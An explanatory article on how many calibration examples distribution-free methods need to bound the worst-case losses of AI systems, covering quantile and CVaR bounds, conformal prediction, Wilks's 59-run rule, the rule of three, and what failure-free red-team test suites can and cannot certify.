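# How many calibration examples are needed to bound extreme losses without distributional assumptions

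## What is being bounded and what a calibration set reveals about it

Before an AI system goes into use, its developer usually tests it on a sample of inputs, has people or another model grade the outputs, and uses the grades to infer how the system will behave on other inputs. The average grade is fairly easy to estimate this way. The worst outcomes are harder to estimate because a sample contains few of them. Statistical methods can bound these outcomes without assuming the grades follow a particular distribution, but they need a larger sample than methods that make such an assumption.

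A company that runs a customer-service chatbot might draw 1,000 exchanges at random from live traffic and have human raters score each reply for toxicity from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most toxic). Each score is a loss, a number that measures how bad one output is. A loss can be graded, as here, or pass/fail, with 0 for an acceptable output and 1 for a failure. The 1,000 scored replies form the calibration set, which consists of labelled examples drawn independently from the distribution of cases the system will handle in deployment and not used to train it. B denotes the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. According to *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), developers often use automatic scorers instead because human scores of this kind are expensive.

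Now a customer asks for a guarantee about the worst 1% of replies. That 1% is the tail mass, tau, and the other 99% is the tail level, beta = 1 - tau. A small tail mass can still cover many outputs. The worst 0.1% of outputs from a billion queries is a million outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands.

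The customer's request could mean several things. The company might promise that 99% of replies score no higher than some value, which is a bound on a loss quantile. It might promise that a particular failure, such as a threat of violence, occurs in at most some small share of future replies, given that the raters found none in the 1,000. Or it might promise that the worst 1% of replies score no more than some value on average, which is a bound on the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

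### Reading the quantile and the CVaR off 20 losses

Both the quantile and the CVaR come from sorting the losses. Here are 20 made-up ones in increasing order:

0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45, 0.95

The k-th smallest loss in a sample is the k-th order statistic, written X(k), so X(1) is 0.00 and X(20) is 0.95. The loss quantile at level beta, called value-at-risk (VaR) in finance, is the smallest value that at least a share beta of cases do not exceed. For beta = 90%, that share is 18 of the 20 losses, and the quantile is X(18) = 0.20. Calibration losses larger than the reported bound are called exceedances, so a reported bound of 0.20 has two. The CVaR at the same level is the average over the worst 10% of cases, here (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) builds the measure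 this way, by sorting a sample and averaging its worst share.

If the raters had given the worst reply 0.50 instead of 0.95, the CVaR would fall to 0.475 and the quantile would stay at 0.20. A quantile marks where the tail begins and does not depend on how bad the losses beyond it are. Acerbi and Tasche criticized VaR partly for this, and Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR for harmful text on similar grounds. Because of this insensitivity, however, one can bound a quantile without knowing the maximum loss, whereas a CVaR bound that holds for every distribution requires a known maximum.

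When the tail does not contain a whole number of cases, the CVaR counts part of one. At a tail level of 92.5% the tail holds one and a half of the 20 losses, all of the 0.95 and half of the 0.45, and their weighted average is 0.78. A single formula, which both Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, and Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use, covers every case:

CVaR = the minimum over eta of [ eta + (1/tau) × E(X - eta)+ ]

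Here eta is a trial cutoff, (X - eta)+ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the cutoff (zero if it does not), and E is the average over all cases. At eta = 0.20, two losses in the list exceed the cutoff, by 0.25 and 0.75, so the average excess over all 20 losses is 0.05. Dividing by tau = 0.10 gives 0.50, and adding eta = 0.20 gives 0.70 again.

The formula matters most for pass/fail losses, where nearly every case ties with others. If 3% of outputs fail, the 95% quantile is 0, because the other 97% have a loss of 0. Averaging every loss at or above that quantile would include all outputs and give 0.03. The CVaR averages only the worst 5% of cases, three fifths of which are failures, so it equals 0.60. For pass/fail losses, the beta quantile is 0 exactly when the failure rate is at most tau.

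The mean loss is a poor guide to extreme losses, since the worst 1% of losses could rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and move the mean by only 0.008. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) tuned an image-labelling model to a mean loss of about 0.05, but the average loss over the worst 10% of images stayed near 0.21 even when they tuned for that average instead.

### From a sample to a guarantee

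The figures 0.20 and 0.70 describe 20 past outputs, and another draw of 20 examples would have given different figures. A certificate concerns the distribution that future outputs will follow, so the company reports a bound higher than the sample value. This bound carries a high-confidence guarantee, meaning that it holds with probability at least 1 - delta over the draw of the calibration set, where delta is the permitted probability that the bound is too low. If many teams each drew their own calibration set and applied the same method, at most a fraction delta of them would get a false bound.

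Delta is easy to confuse with tau. Take a certificate, with tau = 1% and delta = 5%, that the 99% quantile is at most 0.40. If the certificate is true, up to 1% of replies may still score above 0.40. Separately, the method had up to a 5% chance of drawing a calibration set that made the certificate false. The distance between a certified bound and the true or observed value is the bound's slack, and a bound with so much slack that it reaches B is vacuous. (Symbols vary between papers. Alpha is the tail mass in Acerbi and Tasche, the tail level in Mansouri and the target risk in Chen and colleagues.)

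A bound is distribution-free if it is valid for every loss distribution, assuming only how the examples were sampled and, for CVaR, a maximum loss. Such bounds exist because ranks behave the same way under every distribution. If the losses have no ties, the probability distribution of the share of future losses at or below X(k) depends only on k and n. Ties can only increase that share, so a bound derived for the no-ties case remains valid. Snell and colleagues build their bounds on this property of ranks.

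*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same property in terms of bins. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins, and, ties aside, a new loss is equally likely to land in any of them. With 1,000 calibration losses, a new loss has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding them all, but the ranks don't show how far it would exceed them.

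That 1 in 1,001 chance is an average over calibration sets. In a particular set, the largest loss may happen to be mild, and the chance of exceeding it may be several times higher. Standard conformal prediction, which uses ranks in a calibration set to put a margin around a model's predictions, guarantees only this kind of average. A high-confidence guarantee must also account for sets whose largest loss is mild, so it needs a wider margin or more examples.

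All of these results assume that the calibration losses and the future losses are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption limits what counts as a separate example. In their framework for testing whether AI agents are reliable enough for business use, Chatrath and colleagues do not count repeated runs of one task as new cases, so 100 tasks run ten times each would count as 100 examples. They also keep cases from the same patient or customer together in the analysis.

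Missing labels can be a bigger problem than repeated ones. Mansouri imagines a population in which only a quarter of cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1. A model that always predicts 0 is wrong on half the labelled cases. Its CVaR over the worst half of the whole population is 0.25 if every missing label is 0, and 1 if every missing label is 1. Collecting more data in the same way would never show which of these is true.

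### The tail count

The exact values of most losses in a calibration set have little bearing on a claim about the tail. In the list of 20, replacing the lowest 17 losses with zeros leaves the 90% quantile at 0.20 and the CVaR at 0.70. Those 17 examples matter only because their number determines where the tail starts. Their values would help if one could assume a shape, such as a bell curve, that linked the bulk of the distribution to its tail, but a distribution-free method cannot assume one. Without that assumption, two loss distributions can agree on the lower 99% of cases and differ in the top 1% by as much as the loss scale permits.

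The working sample size is therefore the tail count, n times tau, which is the expected number of calibration examples in the tail.

| Calibration examples (n) | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |

The company can expect about 10 of its 1,000 replies to come from the worst 1% and about one from the worst 0.1%, but the actual counts vary with the draw. About 95% of sets of 1,000 will contain between 5 and 16 replies from the worst 1%, and more than a third will contain none from the worst 0.1%.

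Econometricians arrived at the same quantity by a different route. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, call the tail mass times the sample size the order of a quantile, and review how the error of a sample quantile behaves as the sample grows. If the order also grows, the distribution of the error approaches a normal curve. If the tail mass shrinks in proportion, so that the order stays fixed, the error follows a skewed extreme-value distribution however large the sample becomes. They suggest that the normal curve is adequate once the order reaches 30. In simulations reported in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009), an order of 15 to 20 per variable was enough for regressions on continuous variables.

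By either figure, 1,000 examples are enough for textbook error bars on the worst 5% of losses but not on the worst 1%. Distribution-free bounds do not rely on the normal curve, so they stay valid at lower counts, but they become looser.

### The choices, in order

Someone sizing a calibration set must first decide which claim to make. A quantile bound is suitable when all losses beyond some threshold are equally unacceptable. CVaR is suitable when the severity of the worst cases matters, and a failure-rate bound is suitable when the concern is a specific event that has not yet appeared. The claim also determines whether the losses should be graded or pass/fail.

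The evaluator should choose the tail level next, based on deployment volume and the harm at stake. For a chatbot that sends a million replies a day, a 99% quantile bound leaves up to 10,000 replies a day uncovered. The next choice is delta, which Snell and colleagues set to 5% and Shi and colleagues to 10%. Chatrath and colleagues insist that the evaluator specify the loss function, the tail level, the tolerated risk and delta before looking at the held-out results. Otherwise someone could keep adjusting them until the system passed.

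The number of examples needed depends on the tail level. Each tail level has a minimum n below which the data yield no quantile bound, and a useful bound generally takes more than the minimum. In published experiments, Snell and colleagues use 500 examples and the worst 10% of losses, a tail count of 50, and Shi and colleagues compute CVaR from 200 examples and the worst 20%, a tail count of 40. The chatbot company has 1,000 examples but wants to bound the worst 1%, so its tail count is only 10. If the calibration set cannot grow, n determines which tail levels can be bounded.

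The last choice is which bound to use, and it can make a large difference. For the 90% quantile of the loss in the image-labelling task, Snell and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 0.166 from a single order statistic. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which allows the same margin of error at every point of the distribution, gave 0.287, and a method designed to bound the mean gave 0.968, where the maximum possible loss is 1. The actual quantile was around 0.13 to 0.15 in each case.

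Some methods produce tighter bounds by guaranteeing delta only approximately. Chen and colleagues prove that their method reaches the promised confidence as n grows, but they don't guarantee it at any given n. When Shi and colleagues ran the method with 200 examples and a promised confidence of 90%, the risk stayed within the limit in about 84% of trials. Part of that shortfall probably comes from noise in the 500-example test sets they used to measure the risk. A rough normal approximation suggests that this noise alone would lower the measured success rate of a correct bound to about 86%. Chatrath and colleagues compute their CVaR bound by bootstrap, which resamples the observed losses many times. No resample can contain a loss larger than the largest observed, which is a serious weakness when the tail count is near one. They therefore report the number of tail observations next to the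 bound, and when there are too few for a precise bound, they give a verdict of insufficient evidence.

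## The smallest calibration set that gives any quantile bound

The safest quantile bound an evaluator can take from the calibration data is the largest observed loss, X(n). Any higher bound has to come from the maximum possible loss B or from an assumption about the tail. A calibration set is therefore too small if even X(n) is likely to fall below the true quantile.

### From the largest loss to a formula

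Let q be the true beta quantile of the losses. X(n) is too low only if it lies below q, which means that all n losses lie below q. It follows from the definition of the quantile that at most a share beta of cases lie strictly below q. Each calibration loss therefore has a probability of at most beta of landing below q. The losses are independent, so the probability that all n of them land there is at most beta multiplied by itself n times, or beta^n. This gives

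P( X(n) ≥ q ) ≥ 1 - beta^n

The certificate may be false with probability at most delta, so beta^n must be no larger than delta. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(beta), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the minimum:

n ≥ ln(delta) / ln(beta)

For the 99% quantile and a delta of 5%, ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.07, so an evaluator needs 299 examples. The argument holds for every loss distribution, including those with ties. *Exact quantile confidence interval based on order statistics*, from the manual for the statistical software OpenTURNS, states the same condition and lists no solution when n is too small.

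Replacing -ln(beta) with tau, which is slightly smaller, gives a simpler minimum of ln(1/delta)/tau, or 300 examples instead of 299. *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail* (2026) proves that this many examples is always sufficient. At a delta of 5%, ln(1/delta) is almost exactly 3, so the minimum is about 3/tau. The 3/n rule, which bounds the rate of a failure never observed in n tests, uses the same arithmetic.

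| Tail level (beta) | Minimum n, delta = 5% | Minimum n, delta = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each extra nine in the tail level multiplies the minimum number of examples by about ten, because n grows in proportion to 1/tau. Increasing the confidence requires far fewer extra examples, since n grows only with the logarithm of 1/delta. At the 99% level, cutting delta from 5% to 1% raises the minimum by about half, and cutting it to one in a million raises it to 1,375.

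Both patterns follow from the tail count. The probability that a calibration set contains nothing from the tail is roughly e^(−tail count). That probability is about 5% at a tail count of 3 and about 1% at a tail count of 4.6, whatever the tail level.

For a fixed n, the highest quantile level that the largest loss can bound is delta^(1/n). With the chatbot company's 1,000 replies and a delta of 5%, that is 99.7%. It would be 98.5% with 200 replies, 99.4% with 500 and 99.97% with 10,000. The company can therefore bound the 99% quantile, but it could have only 63% confidence that its largest loss bounds the 99.9% quantile.

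These minimums apply to bounds that use a single order statistic. Some other valid methods need far more data. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds a margin of √(ln(1/delta)/(2n)) to the quantile level, and Snell and colleagues explain that the result is usable only if the total does not exceed 1. This requires n to be at least ln(1/delta)/(2 tau²), which grows with the square of 1/tau. At a delta of 5%, the inequality needs 600 examples for the 95% quantile and 14,979 for the 99% quantile, while using the largest loss as the bound needs only 59 and 299. An evaluator who finds that a calibration set is too small for the inequality should check whether a single order statistic would still give a bound.

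With the minimum number of examples, X(n) is a valid bound but not necessarily a low one. Suppose one reply in 1,000 gets the maximum toxicity score of 1. The true 99% quantile is below 1, but about a quarter of calibration sets of 299 will contain at least one such reply, which makes their bound 1 and therefore vacuous. A lower order statistic is less sensitive to a single bad reply, but it needs a larger n.

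### Why no distribution-free method needs fewer examples

A cleverer calculation cannot get a 99% quantile bound with a delta of 5% from 200 examples. Suppose someone claims to have a method that does. Given 200 losses of zero, it returns some value u below B.

A system whose loss is 0 on 98.99% of outputs and B on the other 1.01% has a 99% quantile of B, because slightly less than 99% of its outputs have a loss of 0. The probability that 200 random outputs all have a loss of 0 is 0.9899^200, or about 13%. Whenever that happens, the method reports u, which is too low. Its error rate on this system is therefore at least 13%, well above the allowed 5%.

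The same construction works for any n and beta. As the share of bad outputs shrinks towards tau from above, the probability of missing all of them rises towards beta^n. A method whose guarantee holds for every distribution must therefore satisfy beta^n ≤ delta, the same condition that makes the largest loss a valid bound. For the 99% quantile with delta = 5%, 298 examples are too few, since 0.99^298 is 5.004%.

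The same problem arises if the 200 zeros are replaced with any realistic mixture of mild losses, so a method can't avoid it by giving no bound when the losses are suspiciously identical. Suppose system A produces only these mild losses, while system B produces them 98.99% of the time and the maximum loss otherwise. About 13% of samples of 200 from system B contain only mild losses, and no calculation can distinguish such a sample from one drawn from system A.

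A method can still give a valid bound with fewer examples than the minimum if it chooses what to report at random. With 200 examples, it could report a value below the maximum possible loss on system A up to 37% of the time (0.05 divided by 0.99^200) and still meet its guarantee. For example, it could report the largest observed loss with a probability of 37% and the maximum possible loss otherwise. This bound is valid but no use to a customer. If losses have no upper limit, the method must sometimes report infinity, so no method that always reports a finite number can meet the guarantee below the minimum sample size.

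Assuming that losses vary continuously doesn't help, because the bad outputs can be spread over a narrow range of very high losses instead of sharing one value. Statisticians have studied the same limit for the median, where beta is one half and the formula becomes log2(1/delta). Paul and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC*, trace the argument to a 1974 paper by Lanke about continuous distributions that are symmetric around the median. Lanke put the minimum for a two-sided interval at log2(2/delta), or six observations for 95% confidence. Paul and Kuchibhotla show that Lanke's proof rules out only sample sizes below log2(1/delta), and they construct a valid interval from five observations, although it depends on a number that the analyst picks arbitrarily in advance. Even symmetry, which is a strong assumption, doesn't lower the minimum below log2(1/delta).

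### The smaller minimum for an average-only guarantee

Conformal prediction can produce a 99% bound from 99 examples, fewer than this limit requires, because it guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets.

A new loss is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 bins that the n calibration losses create. Conformal prediction can therefore cover a share beta of new cases on average by using as its bound the calibration loss whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1) × beta, rounded up. That rank exists only if (n + 1) × beta is at most n, so n must be at least beta/(1 − beta). The minimum is 19 examples at the 95% level, 99 at the 99% level and 999 at the 99.9% level, about a third of what the high-confidence bound needs at a delta of 5%.

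Below this size, the standard method returns an infinite bound. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) gives the example of two calibration points, where requesting any tail mass below one third returns every possible outcome. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that an infinite interval meets the coverage requirement but has no practical use, and that regulators concerned with high-impact events often ask for levels this extreme. A two-sided interval needs about twice as many examples because each end requires its own rank. Wang (2026), in *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, gives the smallest total tail mass for such an interval as 2/(n + 1). Losses usually need only an upper limit, so the one-sided figure applies.

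With the minimum of 99 examples, the largest loss is at or above the 99% quantile with probability 1 - 0.99^99, or 63%. The other 37% of calibration sets give a bound that is too low.

The distribution behind these figures can be derived by replacing each loss with its percentile, the share of all cases that do not exceed it. If the losses have no ties, these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the loss distribution. The share of future cases that X(k) covers is therefore the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 - k) distribution with an average of k/(n + 1). *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives this proof, and *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result for conformal prediction to Vovk (2012).

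When the largest of n calibration losses is used as the bound, the probability that coverage falls below c is c^n. The high-confidence guarantee concerns this probability, while the average-only guarantee concerns mean coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the coverage a user actually gets as one draw from the Beta distribution.

| Calibration examples (n) | Average coverage of X(n) | Chance that X(n) covers the 99% quantile | Coverage that 95% of sets reach |
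|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99.00% | 63% | 97.0% |
| 299 | 99.67% | 95% | 99.0% |
| 459 | 99.78% | 99% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

With 99 examples, one calibration set in 20 gives a bound that 3% or more of future cases exceed, at least three times the intended 1%. The share of cases above the bound averages 2% for sets that miss the target and about 0.4% for the rest. The average across all sets is 1%, so the conformal guarantee holds even though more than a third of the sets miss the target.

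Adding examples narrows the spread of coverage across calibration sets, but it does not make a bound that holds only on average hold with high confidence. With 999 examples, conformal prediction at the 99% level uses the 990th smallest loss as its bound instead of the largest. Its coverage is usually within half a percentage point of 99%, but it reaches 99% in only about 54% of calibration sets.

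Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, encountered this problem with models that stand in for expensive engineering simulations. An aircraft designer may want a separate error margin for each region of the airframe, but some regions have very few data points, so coverage there can fall well short of its average. They propose a guarantee about the coverage of a single calibrated predictor instead of average coverage, and show that it converges to the usual guarantee as the calibration set grows.

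### Which guarantee to ask for

An average-only guarantee suits a process that recalibrates often and is judged on its overall record. Suppose the chatbot company releases a new version every week and calibrates each version on 99 fresh replies. The bound will be too low in some weeks and higher than necessary in others, but over a year, the average share of replies above that week's bound will probably be within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%. The guarantee also suits a single prediction from a single calibration set, because it then gives the probability of error before any data are drawn.

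A certificate that a customer accepts once depends on a single calibration set for as long as it remains in force. If the losses in that set happened to be unusually low, the same low bound applies to every reply the chatbot sends, and further traffic doesn't correct it. The customer therefore needs a high-confidence guarantee, which takes at least 299 examples for the 99% quantile at 95% confidence. This minimum also gives a quick check on other people's certificates. A distribution-free bound on the 99% quantile from between 99 and 298 examples may be valid on average, but it can't hold with 95% confidence.

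Recent methods for bounding losses often use the average-only form. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, give each input its own upper bound on the loss, so that a user can see which predictions to distrust. (They write alpha for the tail mass and use tau for the largest loss the user will tolerate.) Locus has three steps:

1. It splits the calibration data in two and uses the first part to train a model that predicts a distribution of possible losses for each input.
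2. For each example in the second part, it finds the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the actual loss fell. If the model is too optimistic, many of these percentiles will be close to 100%.
3. It takes a high order statistic of these percentiles and reads off the loss at that percentile of the predicted distribution for each new input.

The loss on a new case is at or below its bound with probability at least 1 - tau, even if the predictive model is poor. When there are no ties, this probability exceeds 1 - tau by less than 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of examples in the second part.

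Users can also set a tolerated loss and accept only predictions whose bound is at or below it. The share of all cases that are both accepted and worse than the tolerated loss is then at most tau, because any such case must also have a loss above its own bound. The share among accepted cases can be higher. If the rule accepts only a tenth of inputs, a 1% share of all cases could mean that one accepted prediction in ten is bad. Barreto and colleagues therefore provide a separate selection procedure that, with high probability, limits the rate of bad predictions among those accepted.

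The sample-size rules above apply only to the second part of the data. At the 99% level, Locus needs 99 examples there, besides those used to train the model. With exactly 99, the Beta distribution implies a 37% chance that the bounds cover less than 99% of future cases. A user who wanted 95% confidence could use the largest percentile from 299 examples and keep the rest of the method unchanged.

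### Wilks and the 59-run rule

The minimum sample size comes from industrial quality control. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), Walter Shewhart, who founded statistical quality control, needed limits that would contain a stated share of a factory's output. The existing theory assumed that measurements followed a normal distribution, but industrial measurements often didn't. Samuel Wilks's *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits* (1941) showed that, for any continuous distribution, two order statistics from a large enough sample provide such limits with a stated probability.

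In *Statistical Prediction with Special Reference to the Problem of Tolerance Limits* (1942), Wilks asked how much of a second sample would lie beyond an order statistic of the first. If the second sample is a single observation, the probability that it exceeds the largest of the first n values is 1/(n + 1), which is the figure used in the average-only guarantee. Both kinds of minimum thus go back to the same two papers, which Wilks included in his review *Order statistics* (1948). Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, extended the results to every distribution, including those with ties, which is needed for pass/fail grades and rounded toxicity scores.

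The formula is best known today in nuclear safety. Engineers simulate a loss-of-coolant accident repeatedly, drawing uncertain inputs such as the reactor's decay heat at random for each run, and record the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes the requirement that this temperature stay at or below 1,200 °C with 95% probability and 95% confidence. Here beta is 95% and delta is 5%, so the minimum is 59 runs, and the design passes if the highest of the 59 peak temperatures is within the limit.

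Wilks's method needs fewer runs than the obvious alternative of running 100 simulations and taking the 95th or 96th smallest value, and it controls the risk of underestimating the quantile. The alternative's estimate falls below the true quantile about half the time, according to *Wilks-quantile computation*, in the documentation for the French statistical package Uranie. The German safety organisation GRS first proposed order statistics for these analyses, according to Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed AREVA's method of this type in 2003 and Westinghouse's in 2004.

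Passing with 59 runs can require a large safety margin. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the rule on a standard normal distribution, whose 95% quantile is 1.645. The estimate from 59 runs was 2.313, about 41% too high. Glaeser is more concerned about the assumed input ranges, which influence the results much more than the choice of statistical formula does. The 95% refers to simulated accidents, and it applies to real accidents only if those ranges are right.

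## What zero observed failures prove

Suppose the chatbot company's raters find no threats of violence in the 1,000 replies they rated, and the customer asks how often the chatbot might still produce one. The losses are now pass/fail, and the company has to bound the failure rate, the share of all future replies that contain a threat. It cannot use the observed rate of zero as the bound, because a chatbot that threatens violence in one of every 2,000 replies on average would still produce 1,000 clean replies about 61% of the time.

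### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p, one reply is clean with probability 1 - p, and n independent replies are all clean with probability (1 - p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean sheet, meaning a test record with no failures, has a probability of exactly delta:

(1 - p)^n = delta, which gives p = 1 - delta^(1/n)

If the true rate of threats is above this bound, the company had a probability of less than delta of seeing no threats in its sample, and therefore of reporting a bound that is too low. For 1,000 replies with no threats and a delta of 5%, the bound is 0.299%. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day could therefore make almost 3,000 threats a day and still be within the bound.

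Unless n is very small, the bound is close to ln(1/delta)/n, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence (the rule of three) and about 4.6/n at 99%.

| Clean trials (n) | Exact bound, 95% | 3/n | Exact bound, 99% | 4.6/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10.00% | 14.23% | 15.33% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 4.50% | 4.60% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1.000% | 1.523% | 1.533% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 0.459% | 0.460% |

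At 95% confidence, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit that is half a percentage point too high with 30 trials and less than a hundredth of a point too high with 300. It is safe to use because it always overestimates the limit, but smaller samples need the exact formula. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms in 20 components and gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, where the rule would give 15%.

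James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They considered it premature to call such an operation the method of choice on the evidence of a single series.

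Under this rule, showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large sample. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone takes about three billion runs without a failure.

### The quantile minimum read backwards

The rule of three and the minimum sample size for a quantile bound are the same result. A reply counts as a failure if its loss exceeds a chosen threshold, such as a toxicity score of 0.40. The 99% quantile is at most 0.40 exactly when the failure rate is at most 1%. If none of n replies fails, we can conclude this with confidence 1 - delta when 1 - delta^(1/n) is at most 1%, which rearranges to 0.99^n ≤ delta. This same condition gave the minimum of 299 examples.

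In a pass/fail test, the evaluator fixes the threshold beforehand and counts the failures, whereas for a quantile bound, the evaluator fixes the number of exceedances beforehand (zero, if the bound is the largest loss) and uses the data to set the threshold. The probabilities are the same, but the guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator chooses both the threshold and the number of exceedances after seeing the losses.

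### A bound is not an estimate

Observing no failures may not show that a new system is as safe as an old one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has had one. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old one. Bringing the bound down to 0.15% would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

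Winkler and his co-authors object to treating such a bound as the best available figure. Their Bayesian analysis starts by assuming that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, and the same 167 patients then give a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. That limit depends heavily on the starting assumption, so it is not distribution-free. Even supposedly neutral starting assumptions gave upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

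Their other objection also applies to the distribution-free bound. A newborn screening programme had tested about 13,000 babies without a false positive when one author's daughter tested positive. If the false-positive rate is set at its upper bound of 0.023%, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%. With their own estimate of the rate, it is 5.3%. Using the upper bound was meant to be cautious, but it made the disease look less likely. A bound based on zero observed failures is suitable for claiming that failures are no more frequent than some rate. Anyone who uses it in a further calculation should check whether it raises or lowers the result.

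### When some trials fail

If the raters find a few threats, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). After k failures in n trials, the bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures equals delta. With k = 0, it reduces to 1 - delta^(1/n). Larger k has no such simple formula, but a spreadsheet can compute the bound as the 1 - delta quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n - k.

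*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses this bound to decide when a simple model can replace an expensive one. It tabulates the bound for samples of up to 500, with delta set to 10%. The table below gives the paper's case of 300 examples and applies the same formula to 1,000 examples and to a delta of 5%.

| Failures (k) | n = 300, delta = 10% | n = 1,000, delta = 10% | n = 300, delta = 5% | n = 1,000, delta = 5% |
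|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76% | 0.23% | 0.99% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 1.29% | 0.39% | 1.57% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 3.07% | 0.93% | 3.47% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 5.09% | 1.54% | 5.59% | 1.69% |

At a delta of 5%, the first failure raises the bound by nearly 60%, so the evaluator needs 473 examples with one failure to support the same claim as 299 with none. Each later failure raises the bound by a smaller percentage, and the bound gets proportionally closer to the observed rate. With ten failures in 1,000 examples, the bound is 1.7 times the observed rate of 1%.

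All these figures assume that the raters recognise every failure, since a threat they overlook counts as a clean reply.

### Clean sheets in red-team evaluations

Red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model, often produce few failures or none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined what eight widely used test suites could establish. Without running any models, Kaur took the number of prompts in each suite, assumed a true rate of harmful outputs, and calculated the probability that a model with that rate would produce no harmful outputs on the whole suite. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, because an evaluator might take the absence of harmful outputs as proof that the rate is lower than it is.

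For a model that produces a harmful output on 0.1% of prompts, the results were as follows:

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean sheet at a true rate of 0.1% | 95% upper bound from a clean sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73% | 0.95% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 12% | 0.14% |

(The bound for StrongREJECT follows from the same formula as the two that Kaur reports.)

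A run on AdvBench with no failures supports the claim that the failure rate is below 0.57%. That claim is true for this model, so the 59% chance of such a run is not a 59% chance that the bound is wrong. The run does not show that the rate is below 0.1%, which would take 2,995 prompts with no failures at 95% confidence. None of the eight suites is that large. For a target of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

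Kaur also compares how likely a run with no failures is under two failure rates. The ratio measures how strongly such a run favors one rate over the other. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A suite of this size can therefore help show that a common failure has become less common, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a rare one has.

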